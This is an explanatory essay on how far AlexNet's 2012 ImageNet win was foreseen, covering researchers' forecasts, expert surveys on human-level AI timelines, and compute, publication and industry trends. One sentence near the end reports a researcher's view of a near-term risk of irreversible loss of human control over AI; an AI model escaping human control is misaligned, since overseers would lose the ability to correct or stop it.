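The chips, the photographs and most of the techniques behind AlexNet were publicly available before the 2012 contest, so an informed observer could have forecast something like AlexNet's result. Several researchers wrote down what they expected from neural networks or computer vision, but most of their statements were too vague to be judged right or wrong.

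### A guess about CIFAR-10

Andrej Karpathy made the most definite forecast. In April 2011, shortly before a deep learning internship at Google, he tested himself on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, by classifying 400 of them by hand. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (Karpathy, 2011) reports that he got about 94% right, while the best programs got about 80%.

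He credited the 80% to a method by Adam Coates and colleagues. Their program sorts small patches of the training pictures into thousands of groups and describes each new picture by how closely its patches resemble each group. According to Karpathy, a version with fewer groups reached 77%, and one that used randomly chosen patches instead of groups reached 74%. Learning the groups added only three points, so he had little reason to expect a large gain from learned features.

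Karpathy thought that it would be "hard to go above 80%", but that programs might eventually reach 85% to 90%. His main worry was that the 50,000 training pictures were too few to contain an example of everything, since the birds in the test pictures, for instance, came in every size and pose. The upper end of his range depended on how wrong he was about the data.

Karpathy set no deadline, so only an accuracy clearly above 90% could refute his prediction. The AlexNet paper, published the following year, mentions a small convolutional network that got 89% of CIFAR-10 right, which was within his predicted range. In 2015 Karpathy added a note that the best programs had reached 95% and that his prediction was "way off". Reaching 90% would have halved the error rate programs had in 2011, but 95% cut it to a quarter. By then programs had also matched Karpathy's own accuracy, which is uncertain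 by about two percentage points either way because he labelled only 400 pictures.

Karpathy seems to have overestimated the shortage of data. Three months before his post, the Lugano group had made up for some of the shortage by randomly shifting the training pictures. He did not mention the group's network, although its accuracy of 80.5% was slightly higher than the figure he gave for the best programs.

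### What the supporters of neural networks expected

LeCun had argued for years that programs should learn their features. In his May 2008 slides, *Deep Learning* (LeCun, 2008), he described the standard vision programs of the time as shallow, with untrained features, but conceded that only this design could work with 30 training examples per category. The ImageNet challenge later supplied about 1,200 per category. His remark amounts to a conditional forecast that learned features would do better once researchers had many more labelled pictures. The forecast proved correct, but he did not say how many pictures it would take, when they would be available or how large the improvement would be.

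In his slides for a March 2009 talk, LeCun (2009) called learned features the next frontier and gave a theoretical argument for networks with many layers. One of his examples is parity, which means deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A circuit with many layers can combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes N − 1 operations for N digits. A circuit with only two layers has to list every pattern that counts as odd, and there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ of them. For 30 digits, that is 29 operations compared with more than 500 million patterns.

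LeCun took this argument from a 2007 chapter he had written with Yoshua Bengio, another leading advocate of deep networks. The argument gives a good reason to think a deep network might need far fewer parts than a shallow method such as a support vector machine. It does not establish that recognising a strawberry resembles computing parity, or that training would find the right deep network even if one existed. Someone who accepted the argument in 2009 would have favoured deep networks but would not have known whether to expect success in three years or thirty.

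A year before the contest, two of AlexNet's three authors argued against the basic design they would win with. *Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) called convolutional networks "misguided in what they are trying to achieve". It argued that pooling discards some information about position, so the later layers can detect a nose and a mouth but not exactly how the two are arranged, which matters for telling one face from another.

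Hinton presented the same objection at a neural network conference in June 2011. He proposed a new kind of network built from units called capsules, according to the ICANN 2011 blog (2011). This was an early form of the capsule networks that Hooker later discussed.

Hinton and Krizhevsky did not predict that convolutional networks would lose contests. A researcher can think a design is wrong in the long run and still expect it to win next year, especially in a contest where entrants have to name an object but not describe how its parts are arranged. Still, the paper makes it less likely that the Toronto team already saw a large convolutional network as the obvious route to success in mid-2011.

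Many supporters also expected progress to come from unlabelled pictures. In *Feature Learning Escapades*, Karpathy (2014) recalls that during his 2011 internship the excitement was mainly about huge networks that would learn from the internet without labels. Children seem to learn that way, most recent academic work was on this approach, and unlabelled video was much easier to get than labelled pictures. Google's 2012 network, which first learned from 10 million unlabelled images, confirms that researchers were seriously pursuing the idea. AlexNet used only labelled images. The Lugano group had already shown with digits and traffic signs that labelled images could be enough, but many of the people most hopeful about deep learning were working on learning without labels.

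Scherer and Behnke came closer to naming the right ingredients in 2009, when they wrote about GPUs and large collections of photographs, but they did not predict a level of accuracy or a year.

Broader forecasts of AI did include dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that slow hardware had held back AI, and he expected cheap computers to match the power of the human brain in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025. Moravec's reasoning fits the role of GPUs in 2012 quite well. However, neither man forecast progress in image recognition, so AlexNet's score could not confirm or refute either date.

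### Doubts recorded by the other side

The sceptics' opinions are harder to recover. Conference reviews are usually anonymous and private, so much of the surviving evidence comes from people whose papers reviewers rejected. In his 2014 account, for example, Karpathy recalls that deep learning papers had trouble getting into computer vision conferences, and he mentions LeCun's public letter of complaint to CVPR, one of the field's leading conferences.

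The letter was probably about *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which LeCun and his co-authors released that February. The paper describes a system that labels the parts of a scene. If so, some reviewers were unconvinced by a deep learning paper only months before AlexNet. That is useful evidence of the mood in the field, but a reviewer can reject a paper without believing that its method will fail, and a rejected author's complaint is not a neutral record of the reasons.

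Much older doubts have a similar problem. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton recalled that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that the simple neural networks of the time could not do certain easy tasks. Their proof covered only those simple networks, but by Hinton's account they also "strongly implied" that more layers and better training would not help. Hinton was an opponent describing their views half a century later, so his wording doesn't establish that they made this prediction, which would have been bold and mistaken.

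Textbooks and courses are more neutral evidence, because their writers had no particular rival in mind. For example, a 2008 Princeton course made neural networks seem like a backwater to one student. But that account is the former student's impression of a lecture and a textbook, written down about sixteen years later, and calling a field a backwater describes its present more than its future.

### First reactions in autumn 2012

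The Florence conference ran from 7 to 13 October. LeCun called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI. The book came out about a decade later, so the exact words are less reliable than the general reaction.

*Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2012), which LeCun presented at the conference in Florence, described networks that learned features from unlabelled data and applied them to several vision tasks, including object classification. He was enthusiastic about AlexNet, though its result only partly vindicated his work. AlexNet was a convolutional network, the design he had developed, but it won by a wide margin without the unsupervised training he was presenting.

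Nine days after the conference, Karpathy published a gloomy essay about the whole field, *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. The index on his website dates it to 22 October, so the contest result was already public, although the title makes the essay sound like a forecast that AlexNet soon proved wrong. He named ImageNet as one of the tests that vision researchers used but did not mention the new score, and it is unclear whether he had heard of it.

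Karpathy (2012) built *The state of Computer Vision and AI* around a photograph of a man weighing himself in a corridor while Barack Obama, standing behind him, presses a foot on the scale. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors and that Obama's foot is touching the scale, and understand that the extra force will raise the reading. The viewer must also realise that the man cannot see Obama, that people are sensitive about their weight and that the onlookers are laughing because they know what is about to happen. Karpathy could not imagine how to write a program that would do this, or even how to collect data on something like how a scale works. He doubted that more images and a few training improvements would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience of the world.

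He called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with that task. Naming the main object in a photograph is only a small part of what he described, so he could have held the same view even knowing AlexNet's score. A large jump on a benchmark need not change an expert's estimate of the distance to a much harder goal. His essay cannot count as a failed prediction, because "very, very far" does not specify a number of years.

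The New York Times ran a front-page article on deep learning on 23 November, about six weeks after the Florence workshop, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012), a news item from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. IPAM had held a summer school on deep learning that year, organised by LeCun with Hinton and Andrew Ng, so some scientists outside the small circle of specialists were evidently interested before the contest.

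### How memory changes the story

People who know how something turned out tend to remember it as more predictable than they found it at the time, which psychologists call hindsight bias. People recounting a success can also be tempted to exaggerate how surprising it was, because a victory over universal doubt makes a better story than one that colleagues half expected. A memory of 2012 can therefore understate or exaggerate the surprise, and the reader usually cannot tell which.

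Fei-Fei Li recalls in her memoir, as cited by Understanding AI, that a few months into the ImageNet project in 2007, a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far" and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. The mentor's doubt was about the size of the dataset, not about neural networks, and the advice may well have been sensible given what was known then. It is famous only because ImageNet succeeded, whereas similar warnings about projects that failed rarely appear in memoirs.

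Li also writes that after the 2011 contest she began to wonder whether the collection was too hard for most algorithms. She is right that fewer teams entered, with the number falling from 11 in 2010 to four in 2011. She remembers the gains of those years as merely "incremental". The official error fell by 9% in 2011, which looks small next to AlexNet's 36% but might have seemed respectable before AlexNet. We can't tell from her memoir how disappointing that gain felt at the time.

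People's actions are often better evidence of surprise than their memories of how they felt. Li had planned to skip the Florence conference because she had a baby at home in California. When she saw AlexNet's score, she changed her mind and travelled about twenty hours to attend. She may misremember how incredulous she was, but she is less likely to be wrong about having made the trip, since a room full of colleagues saw her there.

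In 2014, LeCun told Science magazine that his early work had lacked the necessary computers and data, as Bohannon (2014) reports in *Helping robots see the big picture*. His 2008 slides support at least the part about data, because they already linked the success of hand-designed features to the small number of training pictures. He therefore held that part of the explanation before AlexNet won with more data and computing power.

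Karpathy is the only person here who left both a numerical forecast from before the contest and a detailed recollection from afterwards. In 2014 he wrote that he had not expected "such an astronomical leap", and his caution in 2011 makes that credible. He added that most of the community had probably not expected it either, but that is only his impression.

Karpathy described another surprise, from the months after the contest. Researchers removed the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet and used the rest to extract features from other collections of pictures. These features beat the best existing methods on many of those collections. Karpathy could easily imagine a world in which a network did very well on ImageNet but was no use for pictures of birds or sculptures, so he considered the features' wide usefulness a separate discovery from the contest score.

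Participants still disagree about how neglected the winning method had been. In a 2015 review in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* calls this misleading. Each side has an interest in its version, since widespread neglect makes AlexNet's victory more impressive and earlier successes strengthen his Lugano group's claim to priority. The contest records partly support both versions, since convolutional networks had won smaller contests in 2011 but had never won the ImageNet challenge before 2012.

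### Who was surprised, and by what

A forecast is easy to score if it names a measure, a value and a deadline, and stating a probability makes comparisons between forecasters fairer. Suppose that in January 2012 two researchers had each given a probability that the next ImageNet winner would have a top-5 error below 20%. The trend from the first two contests pointed to about 23%, so one said 5%. The other, who had followed the news from Lugano, said 30%. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens. After AlexNet's 16.4%, the first researcher would have scored 0.95², or 0.90, and the second 0.70², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the result would have surprised both researchers, but the first considerably more.

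Both researchers are invented, and none of the real statements from before the contest allows this calculation. Karpathy guessed a range on a stated measure but gave no deadline or probability, and his guess concerned a different image dataset. Legg gave a date for human-level AI, but there is no agreed test for that. LeCun, Hinton, and Scherer and Behnke discussed methods without predicting scores. AlexNet's ImageNet result therefore contradicted none of these written forecasts, and the case that it surprised experts depends mostly on what they said later.

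The case that the result surprised researchers is still fairly strong for two people, Li and Karpathy. Li did not expect a neural network to win, and her late decision to fly to Florence fits her account. Karpathy already believed in deep learning, but the size of the improvement surprised him, as did how well the features worked elsewhere. LeCun had long expected learned features to overtake hand-designed ones. If anything surprised him, it seems to have been mainly how little unlabelled data had to do with the result. The score that Hinton and Krizhevsky expected before they trained the network is unknown.

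## Surveys on human-level AI before and after 2012

Hardly anyone made testable forecasts about image recognition before 2012, but many people had answered surveys about when they expected human-level AI. If AlexNet changed experts' expectations for AI as a whole, they should have given earlier dates afterwards. The surveys show no clear shift, but they could hardly have detected one because nobody asked comparable groups the same question before and after the 2012 contest. The first large shift towards earlier dates on a repeated question came between 2022 and 2023.

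### Who answered, and what they answered

In 2006, participants at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, answered an informal poll on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% "never", leaving 18% for anything sooner. The question echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop that launched the field, quoted in Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006). Some people may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Many of the respondents were probably students, and AI Impacts does not know how many there were.

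Later polls reached people with more interest in the subject. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed attendees of a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person, for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). According to their summary in h+ Magazine (2010), the respondents included students, four faculty members, lead researchers at independent AI research organisations and a software patent attorney, and all but four said they were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2040 as their median date for an even chance that AI would pass a Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in conversation. The dates moved by only a few years when respondents imagined an extra $100 billion of funding, although a typo on some forms made this $1 billion.

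In 2011, participants at an Oxford workshop on machine intelligence gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), who report these results in their *Machine Intelligence Survey*, warn that their small, self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

The poll closest in time to AlexNet is the one Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2012, a month after Krizhevsky's talk in Florence, they contacted their first group, participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

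AI Impacts began a different kind of survey in 2016. It wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences, most of whom had never attended a meeting about human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises them.

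| Fieldwork | Who answered | Answers | What the AI must do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Participants at AI@50 | Unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Participants at an Oxford workshop | 35 | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Participants at AI conferences and other researchers | 170 | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
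| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | Same as 2016 | 2042 |

### Why the rows are not a series

In the table, the expected date appears to move ten years closer just after AlexNet, then 21 years further away while deep learning was spreading through the field, but neither shift necessarily means that anyone changed their mind.

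One reason is that the respondents changed. People who travel to a conference on AGI are likely to think it achievable, and AI Impacts cautions that several of these groups probably contain too many optimists. The definition also became stricter. Imitating a person in conversation is easier than doing most jobs, and doing most jobs is easier than doing every task more cheaply than a human worker. A researcher whose views stayed the same could therefore have answered 2040, 2050 and 2061 to those three questions.

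The early polls were also so small that chance could produce large differences between their medians. If we assume that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 years, the standard error of the median is 5.3 years for 35 answers and 2.4 years for 170. The medians of two polls of those sizes would have to differ by more than 11 years for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The medians from the Oxford workshop and Müller and Bostrom's poll differed by ten years. With samples of 700 and 1,700 people, a difference of about three years would be significant.

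Survey teams also combined the answers differently. The Oxford result is the median of the participants' own estimates. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to three points from each respondent, averages the curves and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2060 and 2100 respectively. The median is 2060, but if they give chances of 95%, 40% and 15% by 2052, the average reaches 50% in that year, eight years earlier than the median.

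Response rates fell over the four AI Impacts rounds, from about 22% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A low rate distorts the results only if nonrespondents hold different views. To check this for 2023, AI Impacts looked up details of many nonrespondents, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. Full participation would therefore probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

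The four AI Impacts rows are much more comparable with one another than with the other rows, because their questions on timing stayed almost the same. A flaw that affects every round equally has little effect on the change between rounds. A 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang could have added a point between 2016 and 2022, but it reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

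### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

Each AI Impacts round also included a second version of the question. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by about the time they can do every task, if not sooner, but the estimates for occupations were decades later.

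| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents who got the occupation question first estimated when the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop assistant and an AI researcher would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

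The gap between the two forecasts matters for any claim that an event changed expert opinion. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved one year closer when the question was about tasks but 28 years further away when it was about occupations, so even the direction of change depended on the wording. After 2022 both dates moved closer, which is much more credible evidence that opinion changed.

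A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. On the task question, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. If a survey had used one form in 2011 and the other in 2013, forecasts could have appeared to shift sharply after AlexNet, in either direction, even if opinion had not changed.

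AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of one median year. Combining the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If one contest shifted forecasts by a few years, the shift would be small compared with that 55-year range.

### The missing panel

In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly. This separates changes of mind from changes in who answers, which matters in a field growing as fast as AI. Suppose 100 researchers all expect human-level AI in 2060. A year later, 150 newcomers join them, all expecting it in 2040. The median answer falls by 20 years although nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers who expected a later date could instead hide a real shift toward earlier dates among the original 100.

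Deep learning attracted many newcomers after 2012, so a panel from before the contest would have been especially useful. The closest substitute is a set of interviews by Alexander Kruel. AI Impacts records that he questioned 37 experts between 2011 and about 2012. Interviewing the same people again in 2014 would have shown whether AlexNet and its successors had affected their estimates.

Panels of AI experts now exist, but they started more than a decade too late to compare experts' views before and after 2012. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the best-known one, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. It also surveys the general public. The AI Impacts surveys are not a panel, because each round goes to people who published at the chosen venues in the previous year.

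### The shift after 2022

The shift after 2022 looks real, even though the surveys did not follow a fixed group of respondents. The forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by December 2024. In the six years before the 2022 survey, it had moved only one year earlier, although the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 both appeared in that time.

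The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the added venues do not explain the shift. Among respondents who answered the same form of the question, Grace and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that so large a shift would appear by chance if opinion had stayed the same.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. The following year, two open letters about AI safety received wide publicity, and several countries made their first serious moves towards regulation. Respondents may have learned something new about the technology, or the public debate may have changed how they thought about what they already knew.

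For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year closer on average. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so one year was roughly a tenth of the remaining time. The expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, about a third of the 37 years that remained in 2022. Much of the shift therefore seems to concern the time between achieving those tasks and reaching human-level AI, about which there is far less evidence than about the tasks themselves.

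Nothing comparable exists for the years around 2012. The best evidence that researchers noticed faster progress comes from another question in the 2016 survey. It asked respondents to compare progress in the first and second halves of their time in their area of AI, and 67% said it had been faster in the second half, while 10% said the first. For many of them, the second half would have included the deep learning years. But people may remember recent advances more vividly than old ones, and 60% of respondents also chose the second half in 2023. Without responses to the same question from 2011, nobody can tell how much of the 67% was due to deep learning.

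Although the 2016 respondents had noticed faster progress, they did not predict early dates for human-level AI. Their estimate of 2061 was 45 years away, while the Oxford workshop's estimate of 2050 was 39 years away in 2011. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists a 1972 poll of 67 researchers whose median answer was 50 years. If AlexNet shortened mainstream researchers' timelines, those timelines must have been very long beforehand.

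### Individuals who changed their minds

Hinton says he changed his mind in 2023 about how soon AI could become smarter than people. When he left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so. In interviews that spring he gave two main reasons. Large language models such as GPT-4 could do far more than he had expected, and he had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains because thousands of identical copies can each learn something different and then share all of it at once.

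By this account, the success of his own group's network had not convinced Hinton that human-level AI was near. He was recalling an earlier opinion, so the figure of 30 to 50 years may be imprecise, but it fits the surveys of 2016 and 2022, in which the typical researcher still expected human-level AI to be decades away. Yoshua Bengio also dates his change of mind to early 2023, after using ChatGPT. Neither LeCun nor Karpathy, whose views from autumn 2012 survive, is on record as moving up a date for human-level AI because of the contest.

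More recent changes of mind are often about how dangerous AI is rather than when it will reach human level. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". This implies that he expects very capable systems soon, but he could have raised his estimate of the risk without changing his forecast for human-level AI.

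### Expert forecasts in 2026

Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Neither finding includes a date for human-level AI that could be compared with the fourth AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2042.

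LEAP also shows how easily readers can misunderstand a question. An early report said the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. Panel members had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say this scenario came closest to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

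Researchers in a newer poll gave much earlier dates than those in the fourth AI Impacts survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian news site, reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. But the survey's definition of AGI required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. More than half of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

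Researchers at the leading AI companies may expect faster progress than most of these surveys suggest. According to Portfolio, they are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

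Experts sometimes underestimate benchmark scores, as Karpathy did for CIFAR-10 in 2011, but they do not always err that way. For 15 of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates. Underestimating benchmark scores does not prove that experts' dates for human-level AI are too late, since an AI system can improve quickly on tests without being able to do important parts of most jobs.

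## Attention, money and products after 2012

Experts' dates for human-level AI show no clear shift after 2012, but researchers and companies may still have changed what they did. Training compute was growing faster by about 2010, deep learning's share of research papers rose over the following years, and the largest budgets appeared only from late 2015. These different dates are evidence against the argument that the response to AlexNet was the real break, even if its lead over the earlier trend was moderate. If the response had been the break, papers, purchases and spending should all have turned upwards soon after the contest, and not before.

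### Training compute

The first well-known chart of training compute made 2012 look like a sharp break. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI drew it in 2018 from 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. An addendum the next year covered ten older systems and gave a pre-2012 doubling time of about two years.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They found no jump in compute when the faster trend began, and their results barely change if it begins in 2012 instead. They prefer 2010 because some groups were already training large models on GPUs by then and speech laboratories were turning to deep networks. The earlier rate is estimated from only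 19 systems, so its 95% interval runs from 17 to 29 months, but even doubling every 17 months is far slower than the later pace.

Sevilla and colleagues' data give a doubling time of 3.7 months over roughly the same years as the OpenAI chart, close to the chart's 3.4. They think the chart mixed two trends. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a few companies began to train giant models with about a hundred times as much compute as the existing trend. Excluding these models, compute doubled every 4.5 months. They attribute the giant models to "a drastic departure in funding". If they are right, the clearest jump in compute came three years after AlexNet. However, they first separated the giant models from the ordinary ones by eye.

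AlexNet did not use an unusual amount of compute for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a language model from Johns Hopkins University used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in September 2010, more than any other model it lists for 2010 or 2011. AlexNet used about nine times as many two years later, whereas the average growth rate since 2010, 4.4 times a year, would have produced a 19-fold increase. Google's network trained on unlabelled images, published in July 2012, used slightly more compute than AlexNet.

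Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from increased spending, according to Epoch AI, and arithmetic supports this. If chips double in speed every two years, they contribute a factor of 1.4 a year. Growth of 4.4 times a year requires another factor of 3.1, which has to come from buying more chips or running them for longer. The pattern has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

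### Papers and conferences

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, measured how far deep learning had spread through computer science. They took about 131,000 papers from a large online archive, used a program to find groups of words that tend to occur together in the abstracts, and identified two groups typical of deep learning. They counted a paper as deep learning if it used enough words from either group. By this test, deep learning papers made up 3% of the total before 2012 and 15% afterwards.

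Two averages cannot show when the fivefold rise happened. If the share had been 2% in 2008 and had grown by a steady 35% a year until 2017, it would have averaged 3% before 2012 and 16% from 2012 on. Klinger and colleagues report that the yearly figures rise most visibly after 2012, but their study has no comparison group and was not designed to test whether AlexNet was the cause. Fashion may also have affected the count, since authors had more reason to put "deep learning" in an abstract once the term attracted readers.

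The spread across subjects is harder to explain by wording. Nearly every branch of computer science in the data had a larger share of deep learning papers after 2012 than before, with the biggest increases in computer vision and machine learning. Deep learning papers received an average of 6.2 citations a year, compared with 2.5 for other papers. Part of this gap could exist because papers in popular subjects are cited more, so Klinger and colleagues also compared papers within each subject. In most subjects, deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers, and the difference grew over time.

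Attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, grew from under 2,000 people in 2012 to about 8,000 in 2017. Most of that growth came after 2014, whereas most of the first researchers to switch methods had done so by the 2013 ImageNet contest.

### Purchases and products

Companies reacted quickly to AlexNet when hiring three people was enough. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company in order to sell it, and Google bought it within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. Google announced the purchase in March 2013 and bought DeepMind the following January, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports.

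Google paid at least nine times as much for DeepMind as it had in the first purchase, but the increase is weak evidence of progress in the technology. Google was buying researchers and what they might go on to do, and DeepMind had dozens of employees, so Google may well have paid less per person. DeepMind's best-known result at the time was a program that learned to play Atari video games. Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a hundredth of the compute used to train AlexNet.

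Stock market investors reacted more slowly, valuing Nvidia at less than $10 billion in 2012 and at only slightly more at the end of 2014, although its chips had become the standard for training neural networks. Venture investment in AI companies grew severalfold in the first half of the decade, but those totals are hard to interpret because more companies called themselves AI companies once the label attracted money.

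Products followed research results after anything from seven months to two years:

| Use | Research result | Early product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microsoft's Switchboard network, August 2011 | Google voice search on Android phones, mid-2012 | About 1 year |
| Photo search | AlexNet, October 2012 | Search of users' own photos on Google+, May 2013 | 7 months |
| Translation | Networks that translate whole sentences, September 2014 | Google Translate, Chinese to English, September 2016 | 2 years |

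The speech product came out before AlexNet won, so the contest cannot have prompted it. Neural networks had been used at large scale even earlier. LeCun's cheque reader at one point processed more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI.

Google launched photo search quickly because it could adapt a network that already worked on everyday photographs. Translation needed much more development. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google's 2016 translation system took over a hundred times as much compute to train as its 2014 research system did. A long lag between a first result and a product can therefore mean that the result was far from usable, rather than that the company was slow to notice it.

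### The 2012 contest as a shock

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of the 2012 contest on who publishes AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 were in fields that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

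A plain comparison of the two groups would assume that they would have moved in parallel without AlexNet, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm this. They used a generalised synthetic control instead. It finds trends shared by the 47 other conferences, works out how strongly each AI conference had followed those trends before 2012, and uses this to predict what would have happened there without the contest:

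expected papers = the conference's usual level + the year's general change + its response to shared trends + b × its total number of papers

The effect is the actual number of papers minus the expected number, calculated separately for each type of institution. In this calculation, b is the number of papers expected from that type of institution for each extra paper at the conference.

| Institutions | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with expected |
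|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear difference |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 6 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the pattern to access to computing power. Before 2012, researchers mostly used the same ordinary processors, so they competed on ideas. Afterwards, the advantage went to those who could afford special hardware and hire people who knew how to use it. Training DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, while the yearly budget of Carnegie Mellon University's entire robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, was $90 million. Companies shared some of their advantage, but mainly with leading universities. They added 26 joint papers per conference with the top 50 universities and only four with those ranked 301 to 500.

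Two checks support the method. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering conferences as if they were the AI ones. They also moved the assumed date of the shock to 2009 and found no clear effect in the next three years, so the rise in company papers was not already under way.

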